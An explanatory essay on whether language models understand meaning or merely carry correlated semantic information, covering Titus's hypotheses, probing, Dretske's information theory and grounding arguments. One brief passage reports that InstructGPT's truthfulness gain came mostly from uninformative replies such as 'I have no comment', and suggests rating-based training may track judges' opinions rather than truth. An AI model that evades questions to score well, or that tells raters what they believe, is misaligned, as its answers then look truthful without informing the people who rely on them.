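# Do language models have semantic understanding, or only semantic information?

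## How language models are trained and why their understanding is disputed

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, answer questions, summarise reports and write software, and most of what they produce reads as though its writer knew what the words meant. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand language. Some think they do, at least in part. Others think the models' internal states merely correlate with meanings, as the human writing they learned from does, and that this correlation is enough to explain what the models do.

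Noema's *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* reproduces a short conversation that illustrates the disagreement. A user asks ChatGPT whether computers would work if they were made of wood. ChatGPT replies that they would not, because computers need electricity and metal components. When the user asks why, it says that wood is an insulator and is too weak to withstand the physical pressures. The user then proposes a conductive hardwood, and ChatGPT answers that some hardwoods may conduct slightly, but far too little to power a computer.

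If the model understood the question, it considered an imaginary situation, drew consequences from it, and revised them when the user changed the material. The essay describes such replies as showing a fluent ability to reason counterfactually, that is, about situations that are not real. The rival explanation is that the replies come from patterns in text. People have written a great deal about wood, insulators and computers, and they use these words together in regular ways. "Insulator" is a likely word once "wood" and "electricity" have appeared, and a hopeful "what about" is often followed by a qualified no. A network that had learned enough of these patterns could produce the same replies without understanding anything about wood. Because both explanations predict the same replies, the conversation cannot settle which is correct.

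*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can also draw subtler inferences, such as that a colleague whom people praise only for being "always on time" may not be well regarded. It finds the field deeply divided over whether a model that draws this inference understands what it reads. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus has stated the sceptical answer most fully, in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024). Her case depends less on what the models can do than on how engineers build them and what happens inside them.

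### From text to a chat model

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own, and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are unrelated to the word's meaning. The model replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

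(The engineers' vocabulary makes it easy to assume an answer to the question under dispute. Titus puts an asterisk after words like "attention*" and "learning*" when she uses them in the technical sense, so that nobody takes the resemblance to human attention or learning for granted.)

As the network processes an input, it computes lists of numbers called activations. It computes them anew for each input, unlike its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed in ordinary use. At the last layer, the network converts its activations into an estimate of the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

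Language models are trained to predict the next token in a text. Engineers feed the network text, much of it from the internet, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly so that this token would have scored higher. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it, and the quantity of text can be enormous. When the finished model writes, it computes the probabilities, a program picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. To researchers' surprise, models trained only to predict the next token turned out to handle a vast range of tasks, as Keller and Eisenmann note.

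After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, using instructions paired with suitable responses and feedback from human raters. For ChatGPT, as Titus recounts from OpenAI's description, trainers wrote example conversations and ranked alternative responses. The developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses in the raters' place, and then adjusted ChatGPT to produce responses that scored highly.

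More recently, developers have added training on tasks with checkable answers, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model generates intermediate tokens before it answers, software checks the answer, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This stage rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to human text, but it starts from the parameters that next-token prediction produced.

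### Looking inside

Researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly, which they cannot do in a brain. They use this access in two main ways. They train probes, which are small separate models that read some property from the network's activations. They also perform interventions, deliberately changing the activations to see how the output changes.

Van Duijn and colleagues explain the difference with a story that psychologists tell to children. Maxi puts chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to the green one. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. A model that answers "the blue cupboard" may have kept track of what Maxi believes, or the story and its answer may have appeared many times in its training data. A researcher can train a probe to read from the model's activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from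 where it really is. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the difference between Maxi's belief and the chocolate's real location. The researcher can then change the activations so that the encoded belief shifts from blue to green. If the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief probably helped cause its answer.

A successful probe is limited evidence on its own, because a powerful probe can learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the network, and a network may encode information it never uses. In an experiment described by Keller and Eisenmann, Bürger and colleagues collected activations from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, while it processed true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. After some preprocessing of the activations, the classifier sorted new, unambiguous statements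 with 94% accuracy. The activations evidently contained information about truth, but interventions are needed to test whether the model's later computation used it. On linguistic understanding, van Duijn and colleagues rate the evidence from interventions as sparse, compared with extensive evidence from behaviour and a growing body from probes. Interventions require access to the network's parameters, which restricts most of this research to small models and narrow tasks.

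### Two hypotheses

Titus's argument covers more than chat programs. She defines "statistics-of-occurrence models" as any models designed to represent statistics about where words occur, or optimised to predict text from such data. These statistics include how often two words appear near each other, how similar their positions in a body of text are, and how probable a word is as the next one. For systems that handle pictures, they also include the probability that an image goes with a caption. A computer can calculate all of these without any information about what the words mean.

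Word2Vec, a 2013 system that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur nearby, is an early member of the class. The class also includes BERT, which fills in missing words; GPT-3, which predicts the next word; ChatGPT; and the image generator DALL-E. Titus doubts the strategy of using statistics of occurrence as a stand-in for meaning, and she expects the doubt to apply to any system built on that strategy. She does not call them all large language models because her objection does not depend on size and Word2Vec is not strictly a language model.

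Titus sets out two hypotheses about this class of models. The Semantic Hypothesis is that we can rightly attribute to them some form of semantic understanding, or at least the grounds of it. She words this broadly so that her criticisms apply both to people who think ChatGPT understands English and to people who think it has only the beginnings of such an understanding. The Statistical Hypothesis is that the models' behaviour "piggybacks" on the human capacity for meaningful language without replicating it. People place words according to what the words mean, so a record of word placement is indirectly a record of meaning. In her view, the models do not function to represent or produce meaningful text; "they just reflect the semantic information that ...".

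Sceptics of this kind can accept, as Titus does, that models carry semantic information, in the sense that their internal states correlate well enough with meanings. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds strong evidence that internal states encode the semantic structure of the input, and explains why many philosophers remain unconvinced. A model acquires these states by predicting text, whereas on their theories meaning depends on bodily action, social participation or inquiry that is accountable to the truth. Titus instead requires that the contents of a system's states causally explain how it works and behaves. She prefers the Statistical Hypothesis because she thinks it explains the same behaviour more simply.

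Titus finished the paper in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and wrote that its arguments should still largely apply to more advanced models. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list AI's mathematical results from 2026 alone: in May AI refuted an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and in November Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the behaviour of prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede refuse to call such results proofs, because they hold that a proof has to give people insight and understanding. Titus's case did not depend on any limit to what models can do, so no achievement refutes it directly, but the Statistical Hypothesis now has much more to explain than it had in 2023. Her definition of the class also fits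 newer models somewhat less well. She judged that training on human ratings does not plausibly make a model sensitive to meaning, but training on checkable answers became widespread only after she wrote, and a model trained this way is no longer optimised for text prediction alone.

### The earlier dispute

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the point to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islanders, learns the statistical patterns of their messages and impersonates one of them. It fails when the other islander asks for help against a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. In lecture slides, Bender adds that babies do not learn a language from television or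 radio alone. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training text, but its title became a lasting slogan for sceptics. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe two entrenched camps. They cite a poll that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five standard positions and places Titus in the most sceptical, though Søgaard suspects that its defenders mean something milder than they write.

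### Why the answer matters to users

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about when a language model will fail. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT had to pick the statement that fitted a short argument. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the choices were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT scored close to human level. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score dropped to roughly that of random guessing. Anyone who had taken the original score as a sign that BERT could follow arguments would have wrongly trusted it with new ones.

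BERT is an old model, and one exposed shortcut does not show that its successors work the same way. Still, people now use such systems in places where a hidden shortcut could hurt someone. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that how much a machine understands affects how far people should trust it in driving, medical diagnosis, caring for the elderly and teaching children. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines how closely people need to supervise it. Titus warns that people who credit models with understanding they lack may put too much trust in their answers.

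Misplaced doubt can also do harm. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an "anthropocentric bias", the habit of dismissing a machine's ability because it doesn't work in a recognisably human way, or of holding machines to standards that people would not meet either. A doctor with that habit might ignore a correct warning from a diagnostic system.

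## What it means to carry semantic information

Both sides can agree that language models carry semantic information. Titus defines a model as carrying this information when formal properties inside it correlate well enough with semantic ones. Formal properties are the ones an engineer can describe without mentioning meaning, such as the numbers in a vector or the distance between two vectors. Semantic properties include what a word refers to and how its meaning relates to the meanings of other words. For example, if the vectors for countries have a regular geometrical relation to the vectors for their nationalities, the model carries information about nationality.

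The definition is easy to meet. The vector for "Cambodia" can carry information about Cambodia without the kind of causal connection to the country that many philosophers expect of a representation. The model doesn't have to use the correlation, and Titus leaves open how strong it has to be.

### Certainty and function

An older account is stricter. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information as an objective feature of the world, which exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

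P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

Dretske argues that high probability is not enough for carrying information. He imagines a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say they have the information that it is. He also wants information to survive copying. If the threshold were 90% and each of two links in a chain were 91% reliable, the reliability from end to end could fall to about 83%, so the information would be lost even though each link had passed it on. Language models are at the end of such chains, since facts influence what people write and that writing influences a network's parameters.

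Suppes replies in *Probability and information* that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, though not one that ruins Dretske's wider project. The requirement would be severe for language models. Bürger and colleagues' classifier sorted true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, so by Dretske's standard its user is no better off than the person with the bag. The activations behind that classifier still count as carrying semantic information under Titus's looser wording.

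Language models more easily meet another of Dretske's conditions, that the correlation must not be a coincidence. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the neighbour's room, even if both happen to be equally warm, because a temperature change in the neighbour's room would not change the reading. The correlation between word placement and meaning is not a coincidence, because people choose and arrange words for their meaning.

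A single signal can carry many pieces of information. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his remark may carry the information that he speaks English, which is not part of what the sentence means. Philosophers often discuss an internal state of frogs that correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. These correlations alone do not determine which of these the state represents, if it represents any of them.

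One remedy is to ask what a state's function is. In Dretske's theory of belief, brain structures acquire the function of carrying a certain kind of information through learning, and a false belief occurs when one of them fails to perform that function. According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a correlation contributes to what a state represents only if it helps explain how the system performs its tasks, and evolution, learning or a similar process must have made that performance stable. If a state's function is to indicate dogs, then its response to a wolf is a mistake and not just an exception to a correlation. Titus relies on the same distinction when she grants that models carry semantic information but denies that they have the function of carrying it.

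### An example in bits

Engineers measure information as a reduction in uncertainty. Imagine a state inside a network that is either on or off. Half of the texts that the network processes are about dogs, and the state matches the topic 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Before looking at the state, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the topic, as with the toss of a fair coin. Afterwards, the observer's best guess is wrong one time in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

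H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The difference, 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the state and the topic. A state that matched the topic only 10% of the time would carry just as much information, because the observer could guess the other topic each time.

This calculation doesn't depend on what happens after the state switches on. If an engineer cut every connection from the state to the later layers, the state would still carry 0.53 bits about dogs. The figure also doesn't show what the state responds to. A state that responded only to the words "leash", "kennel" and "bark" might also match the topic 90% of the time. Dretske insists on this difference between an amount of information and its content. A throw of a fair die, for example, generates about 2.6 bits whichever face comes up.

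### Word position as a guide to meaning

Words like "leash" indicate a text's topic because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces to Zellig Harris in 1954. For example, "policeman" and "man" can both complete "The ... found the suspect", and their meanings overlap. The match is imperfect, since "hot" and "cold" also fit many of the same sentences despite being opposites. Titus reads the hypothesis as describing only a correlation, while some theorists go further and hold that such patterns constitute meaning.

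In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) used this correlation in the two versions of Word2Vec. CBOW predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it, while skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. In both, words with similar surroundings get similar vectors.

Researchers then test the vectors with analogies, such as "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what?" They subtract the vector for "Switzerland" from the vector for "Swiss" and add the resulting offset to the vector for "Cambodia". For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, with "Switzerland" at (2, 1), "Swiss" at (2, 3) and "Cambodia" at (5, 1), the offset would be (0, 2) and the sum would be (5, 3). The researchers then find the word whose vector points in the direction closest to this sum, leaving out the three words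 in the question. The answer is correct if that word is "Cambodian".

Mikolov and colleagues assembled 8,869 semantic questions, on topics such as capitals, currencies and family terms, and 10,675 syntactic ones, on topics such as plurals and past tenses. (They classed nationalities as syntactic.) CBOW correctly answered 24% of the semantic questions and 64% of the syntactic ones, and Skip-gram 55% and 59%. Modern models score far higher, but these results were striking in 2013. Both models were trained only to predict nearby words, the vocabulary contained about 82,000 words, and even a synonym of the right answer counted as a mistake.

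Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that part of this success has a simpler explanation. "Switzerland" and "Swiss" probably have similar vectors, so the offset between them is small, and adding it to the vector for "Cambodia" barely changes it. The method may then return "Cambodian" because it is the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia". When Linzen stopped excluding the words in the question, the method returned the word it had started from, here "Cambodia", in 93% of cases. For plurals, ignoring the offset and picking the nearest neighbour scored 70%, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored 45%. Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69% when going from city to state to 17% when going from state to city, plausibly because one state contains many cities.

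Still, the full method beat these shortcuts in every category. In one set of vectors it averaged 60%, 36 percentage points more than picking the nearest neighbour. The offsets therefore carry some information about how words are related. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that they capture some semantic relations better than others, and traced deeper limits to the geometry of vector spaces. Linzen's result mainly changes our view of what the vectors carry information about. If "Cambodian" is the nearest neighbour of "Cambodia", this closeness correlates with a link in meaning, so it is semantic information under Titus's definition. But it is only the information that the two words are somehow related, which is much less than the information that one names the nationality of the other.

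### How easily information arises

Semantic information is common because correlations are common. A tree's rings carry information about its age and the wet and dry years it has lived through. A library catalogue carries semantic information in Titus's sense, since its shelf numbers correlate with the books' subjects, but nobody thinks the catalogue understands the books.

Climate models are closer to neural networks, because they too compute many numbers that people interpret afterwards. For example, researchers look for the jet stream, a band of strong wind, in the output of these models. *The Link between Gulf Stream Precipitation and European Blocking* (2024) smooths the simulated winds over several days, averages them along each line of latitude, and takes the latitude where the average is highest. The paper describes its resulting measure of northward shifts as fairly crude, since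 it misses days when the jet splits in two. *Polar Jet Stream Fluctuations in an Energy Balance Model* (2019) uses a simpler method on a simulated planet covered in water, placing the jets where temperature changes most steeply with latitude. The simulated winds affect the simulated weather, but the scientists supply the idea of a jet stream and its latitude, and a climate simulation would run the same way if nobody calculated that latitude.

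Sometimes the information is already in a network's input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that change over time. Under mild conditions, a sequence of 2n + 1 measurements of one quantity is enough to reconstruct the behaviour of a system with n variables. If a network predicts the next measurement from such a sequence, its input already contains the information about the hidden system, even if the network seems to have discovered that system itself. Similarly, simple linear operations on tables of which words occur together in text yield a rough picture of gender and of countries and their capitals.

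Li and colleagues therefore call a network's internal model of the world "learned" only if no comparably simple function could extract the same model directly from the input. In a well-known result, Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe can read places and dates from language models' activations. By their own standard, Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the networks learned this information rather than merely passing it on from the input.

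### What a successful probe shows

A probe can mislead in a similar way because it is also trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a network's activations preserve everything in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a part-of-speech probe, which could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the network encodes about the word's role in a sentence.

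The difficulty remains when the information is measured in bits. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and a property. But a network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the text's topic than the text does. The network can only make that information easier to extract, and how easy it looks depends partly on the probe.

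Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the set that the real task uses, so that "dog" might be number 17 wherever it occurs. No fact about language predicts these labels, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one gives its selectivity. They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

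| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. But the large one learned arbitrary labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so we can infer little about ELMo from its high score. The layer of ELMo that seemed to encode grammar best also depended on the measure. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

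Researchers still use the method, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents as a baseline for probes, but it has known faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solver is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read from a random model instead of a trained one. Memorising must therefore depend on both the network and the probe, and selectivity does not cleanly separate their contributions.

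MIT News describes a different check, on a language model that processed instructions for a robot. Researchers changed what the instructions meant and trained a new probe to extract the new meanings from the same activations. If the interpretation had come from the first probe rather than the model, the second probe should have been equally accurate. It made errors, which suggests that the model's activations encoded the original meanings better than the altered ones.

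Neither check shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Suitable equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents it. A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues describe a network in which one part of the activations contains a model of the world, but the later layers read only the other part. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the activations of real models hold information beyond what appears in their next-token predictions.

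Correlated properties are at least as troublesome for the dispute about understanding. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) considers a probe that reads a word's grammatical category from activations with 85% accuracy. The network may not encode grammatical category itself, but another property that correlates with it. Likewise, the imagined state that matches texts about dogs may encode the topic or only the vocabulary of dog-owners. A control task replaces the true labels with random ones, which breaks their connection to both. High selectivity would therefore show that the probe had found something real in the activations, but not which of the two it was.

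### What both sides can accept

Coverage of a recent experiment shows how easily people move from finding information in a model to crediting it with understanding. Researchers compared the internal states of several open models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, as they processed sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that the models tell these categories apart internally, and answers in its headline that, on a basic level, they do understand the world. Under Titus's definition, the result establishes that the models carry information about what is possible. A sceptic can accept this, because people presumably write about impossible events in different words and settings from possible ones. Someone who credits the models with understanding can accept it too, and add that a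 system would need such information to understand anything.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, credit language models with forms of understanding. Any model that learns to predict sequences from a complex process, they explain, will develop internal variables that correlate with the variables of that process. Correlation alone does not make an internal variable about the thing it correlates with, so they also look for evidence from interventions that the variable helps cause the model's behaviour.

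## What understanding requires beyond information

A system can carry information that does not affect what it does. According to Titus, understanding does affect behavior, since a person who understands a question answers it as they do because of what it means. Her Functioning Criterion requires that, for any system that understands, we can causally explain how it works by citing "the semantic relationships among its states and processes", where the relevant states and processes are those that have content. This way of working must also typically drive both how the states change and how the system behaves.

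Suppose someone hears that Rex is a poodle and concludes that Rex is a dog. The first belief leads to the second because their contents are related, since all poodles are dogs. A parrot might also say "dog" after hearing "poodle", but the explanation would be a relation between sounds, if it had learned that one often follows the other.

Titus offers the criterion only as a necessary condition for understanding. A system that fails it does not understand, but one that meets it might still lack something else that understanding requires. She mentions consciousness and bodily interaction with the things we think about as possible further requirements, but takes no position on either.

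She also avoids the philosophical dispute over what a representation is by comparing explanations. She asks whether we explain a system's behaviour better by assigning natural-language meanings to its states or by assigning them other properties, such as facts about where words occur. The system passes only if the semantic explanation is better. Researchers can investigate this, but the answer depends on which rival explanation they consider and on what makes one explanation better than another.

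### Five cases

Titus assumes that people and many animals have semantic understanding and that laptops, toasters, bacteria and trees do not. Simpler and stranger systems are a useful test of the criterion.

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, but the strip and switch completely explain why the heating starts, so saying that the strip represents the cold adds little. The thermostat also doesn't have several contents whose relations could guide it. It probably doesn't meet the requirements for understanding, although its maker chose the strip because its shape varies with temperature.

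A pocket calculator is harder to judge. When someone types 7 × 8, an engineer can trace the voltages that lead to 56 without mentioning numbers. But that doesn't explain why the calculator also gives the right product for millions of other pairs, or why a calculator with quite different circuits gives the same answers. The obvious explanation is that both machines have states that stand for numbers, and that both multiply. The calculator therefore seems to meet the criterion for numerals, if not for natural language, but hardly anyone would say that it understands arithmetic. The criterion is only a necessary condition, so a language model could meet it and still be far from understanding.

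In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It might talk as well as a person, but it fails the criterion because its entries do not affect one another. If the programmers changed one line about the capital of France, everything else the machine could say about Paris would stay the same. Meaning helps explain why the machine has the stored lines it does, but only because the programmers understood the lines and chose them for their meaning.

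In Searle's Chinese Room, a person follows a rulebook to write Chinese replies that pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their shape is never enough for understanding. On Titus's criterion, the person does not understand Chinese, because the shapes of the symbols and the instructions in the book explain everything the person writes. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system, including the book, understands. Whether the system meets Titus's criterion depends on what is in the book, which Searle's story leaves open. A lookup table like Block's would fail, but a book with rules for keeping a record of who did what in a conversation, revising it and using it to choose replies might pass, even though the person inside would still be matching shapes. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, in *Understanding without Consciousness*, defend the view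 that machines can understand, but agree with Searle about the original room because they consider its rulebook too primitive to model the structure of meaning.

People meet the criterion, although not in everything they do. The meaning of a request for salt explains why a guest hands it over, but the meaning of a prayer does not explain the sounds a guest makes when reciting it in a language they never learned. The word "typically" in the criterion allows for such exceptions, but Titus does not say how many a system may have. This matters for language models because they may produce some answers by rote and others in a more sophisticated way.

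### How content can explain behaviour

All these verdicts face the difficulty that the content of a system's internal states may have no effect on what the system does. A computer's circuits respond to voltages, and each layer of a language model computes its activations from earlier numbers by arithmetic. The numbers would have the same effects whatever they stood for. Neurons similarly respond to chemicals and electric charge. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske illustrated the problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would break even if they meant nothing. If content is always irrelevant in this way, no computer can meet the Functioning Criterion, and perhaps no person can either.

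Titus deals with this by allowing a system to meet the criterion even if only formal properties ultimately drive it. It is enough that we can explain why the system works as it does by citing the contents of its states and the way its transitions respect the relations between those contents. She favours a more demanding view, but adopts this one because it is widely accepted and easier to satisfy. It lets people meet the criterion. It also means that nobody can dismiss a language model merely because it runs on arithmetic, so her case has to rest on the comparison between explanations.

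Dretske's own answer distinguishes two kinds of cause. A triggering cause sets off an event, while a structuring cause explains why it leads to that event rather than another. In a thermostat, a drop in temperature bends a metal strip, which triggers the heating. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why the bending strip turns on the heating instead of opening the garage door. Learning can also create such connections. Suppose a bird eats a poisonous butterfly, falls ill and afterwards avoids butterflies with the same markings. A state in its brain responds to those markings, and the illness connected that state to avoidance because the state indicated the poisonous kind. When the bird next sees such a butterfly, neurons trigger its retreat, and what the state indicates helps explain why those neurons have this effect.

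For Dretske, it matters that the bird's own learning made the connection. The thermostat's maker knew what the strip indicated and used that knowledge, so the content explains what the maker did. A language model falls between the two. Engineers choose the training method, but training sets the parameters, and nobody decides in advance what each internal state should indicate.

According to Shea, the role of content is to explain success and failure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates this with place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that become active at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the connections between them form a kind of map. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way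 to a goal. The firing of neurons explains each movement of the rat's legs, but to explain why the rat reaches the food, we also have to mention that the map matches the maze, which a description of the brain alone leaves out.

To apply this account, we need to know what counts as success, which Shea defines by what made the behaviour persist. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. This habit persisted because such things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet instead has failed.

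### Selection by training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply theories of this kind to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how a list of numbers could refer to something in the world without depending on a person to interpret it. This is a new version of a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. He described a learner who has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, so each definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

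On one account, understanding requires an internal state that carries information about a thing through some chain of causes, and that has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. On this view, language models easily meet the informational condition, because the text they learn from is written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can refer to it because others have told them about it.

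The selection condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next token appears to concern only language. The main argument that models meet it relies on the later stage of training, in which developers reward some responses over others. Suppose judges rank a model's responses purely by factual accuracy, and developers adjust the model to favour the more accurate ones. Internal states then persist partly because they help to produce true answers. This gives them a function that involves the world, and they fail to perform it when they lead to a false answer. The model need not be accurate in general, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

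More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction alone can sometimes have this result. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently if it tracks the situation. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. It developed internal states that encode the board, and altering them changed its predictions accordingly. They expect this only in limited domains, because ordinary text lacks the fixed rules of a board game.

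A sceptic can accept this kind of theory and still doubt the argument from human ratings. Judges reward answers they believe are true, so training might select for states that track the judges' opinions. Titus points to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT trained with human rankings. It scored twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but nearly all the gain came from uninformative replies such as "I have no comment". Training on calculations and programs that software can check is less open to this objection, because a wrong answer gets no reward, even if it looks plausible.

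Other critics think the conditions are too easy to meet. In a later blog post of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that what matters is whether training selected a system's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that any PID controller passes this test too. These common devices keep a machine's speed or temperature steady, and people tune their settings until they work. If Kryszak is right, either the controller's states also refer to the world or reference requires more than these two conditions.

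The conditions also make reference depend on a system's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two networks would give the same answers, yet on their view the untrained network's states refer to nothing, because nothing selected them. This is hard to reconcile with the Functioning Criterion, which concerns how a system works, since both networks work in the same way. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of what AI systems represent that does not rely on such histories.

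Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. They regard reference to the world as a possible step towards understanding, but unlikely to be enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what showing that models refer to the world would achieve. It would at least answer the objection that a model trained on text cannot have states about anything else.

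### Maps of words and maps of the world

Williams starts from structural correspondence, the kind of relation a map has to a city. In several language models, for example, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Such correspondences are too common to count as representation on their own, so Williams adds two conditions, both adapted from Shea.

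One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relations that make up the map. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their shades might happen to mirror some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain reacts to their colour. Language models seem to react to some relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that models answering questions about capitals add a particular vector partway through the computation, which turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams treats the result as suggestive.

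The other condition, success relevance, is that the system must succeed at its task because its internal structure matches the thing it supposedly represents. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids, and the brain might even respond to the distances between its states, but asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

For a language model, this depends on what its task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that for a while almost nobody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Training on text prediction rewards the likely word whether or not it is true, whereas human raters reject false answers because they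 are false. A model trained only on text prediction therefore has the task of predicting text, while one also trained on human ratings can have the task of answering correctly.

This does not determine what either model represents. A text predictor might use an accurate map of the world to work out what people will write, and a model whose task is to tell the truth might rely on word patterns that usually lead to true answers. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

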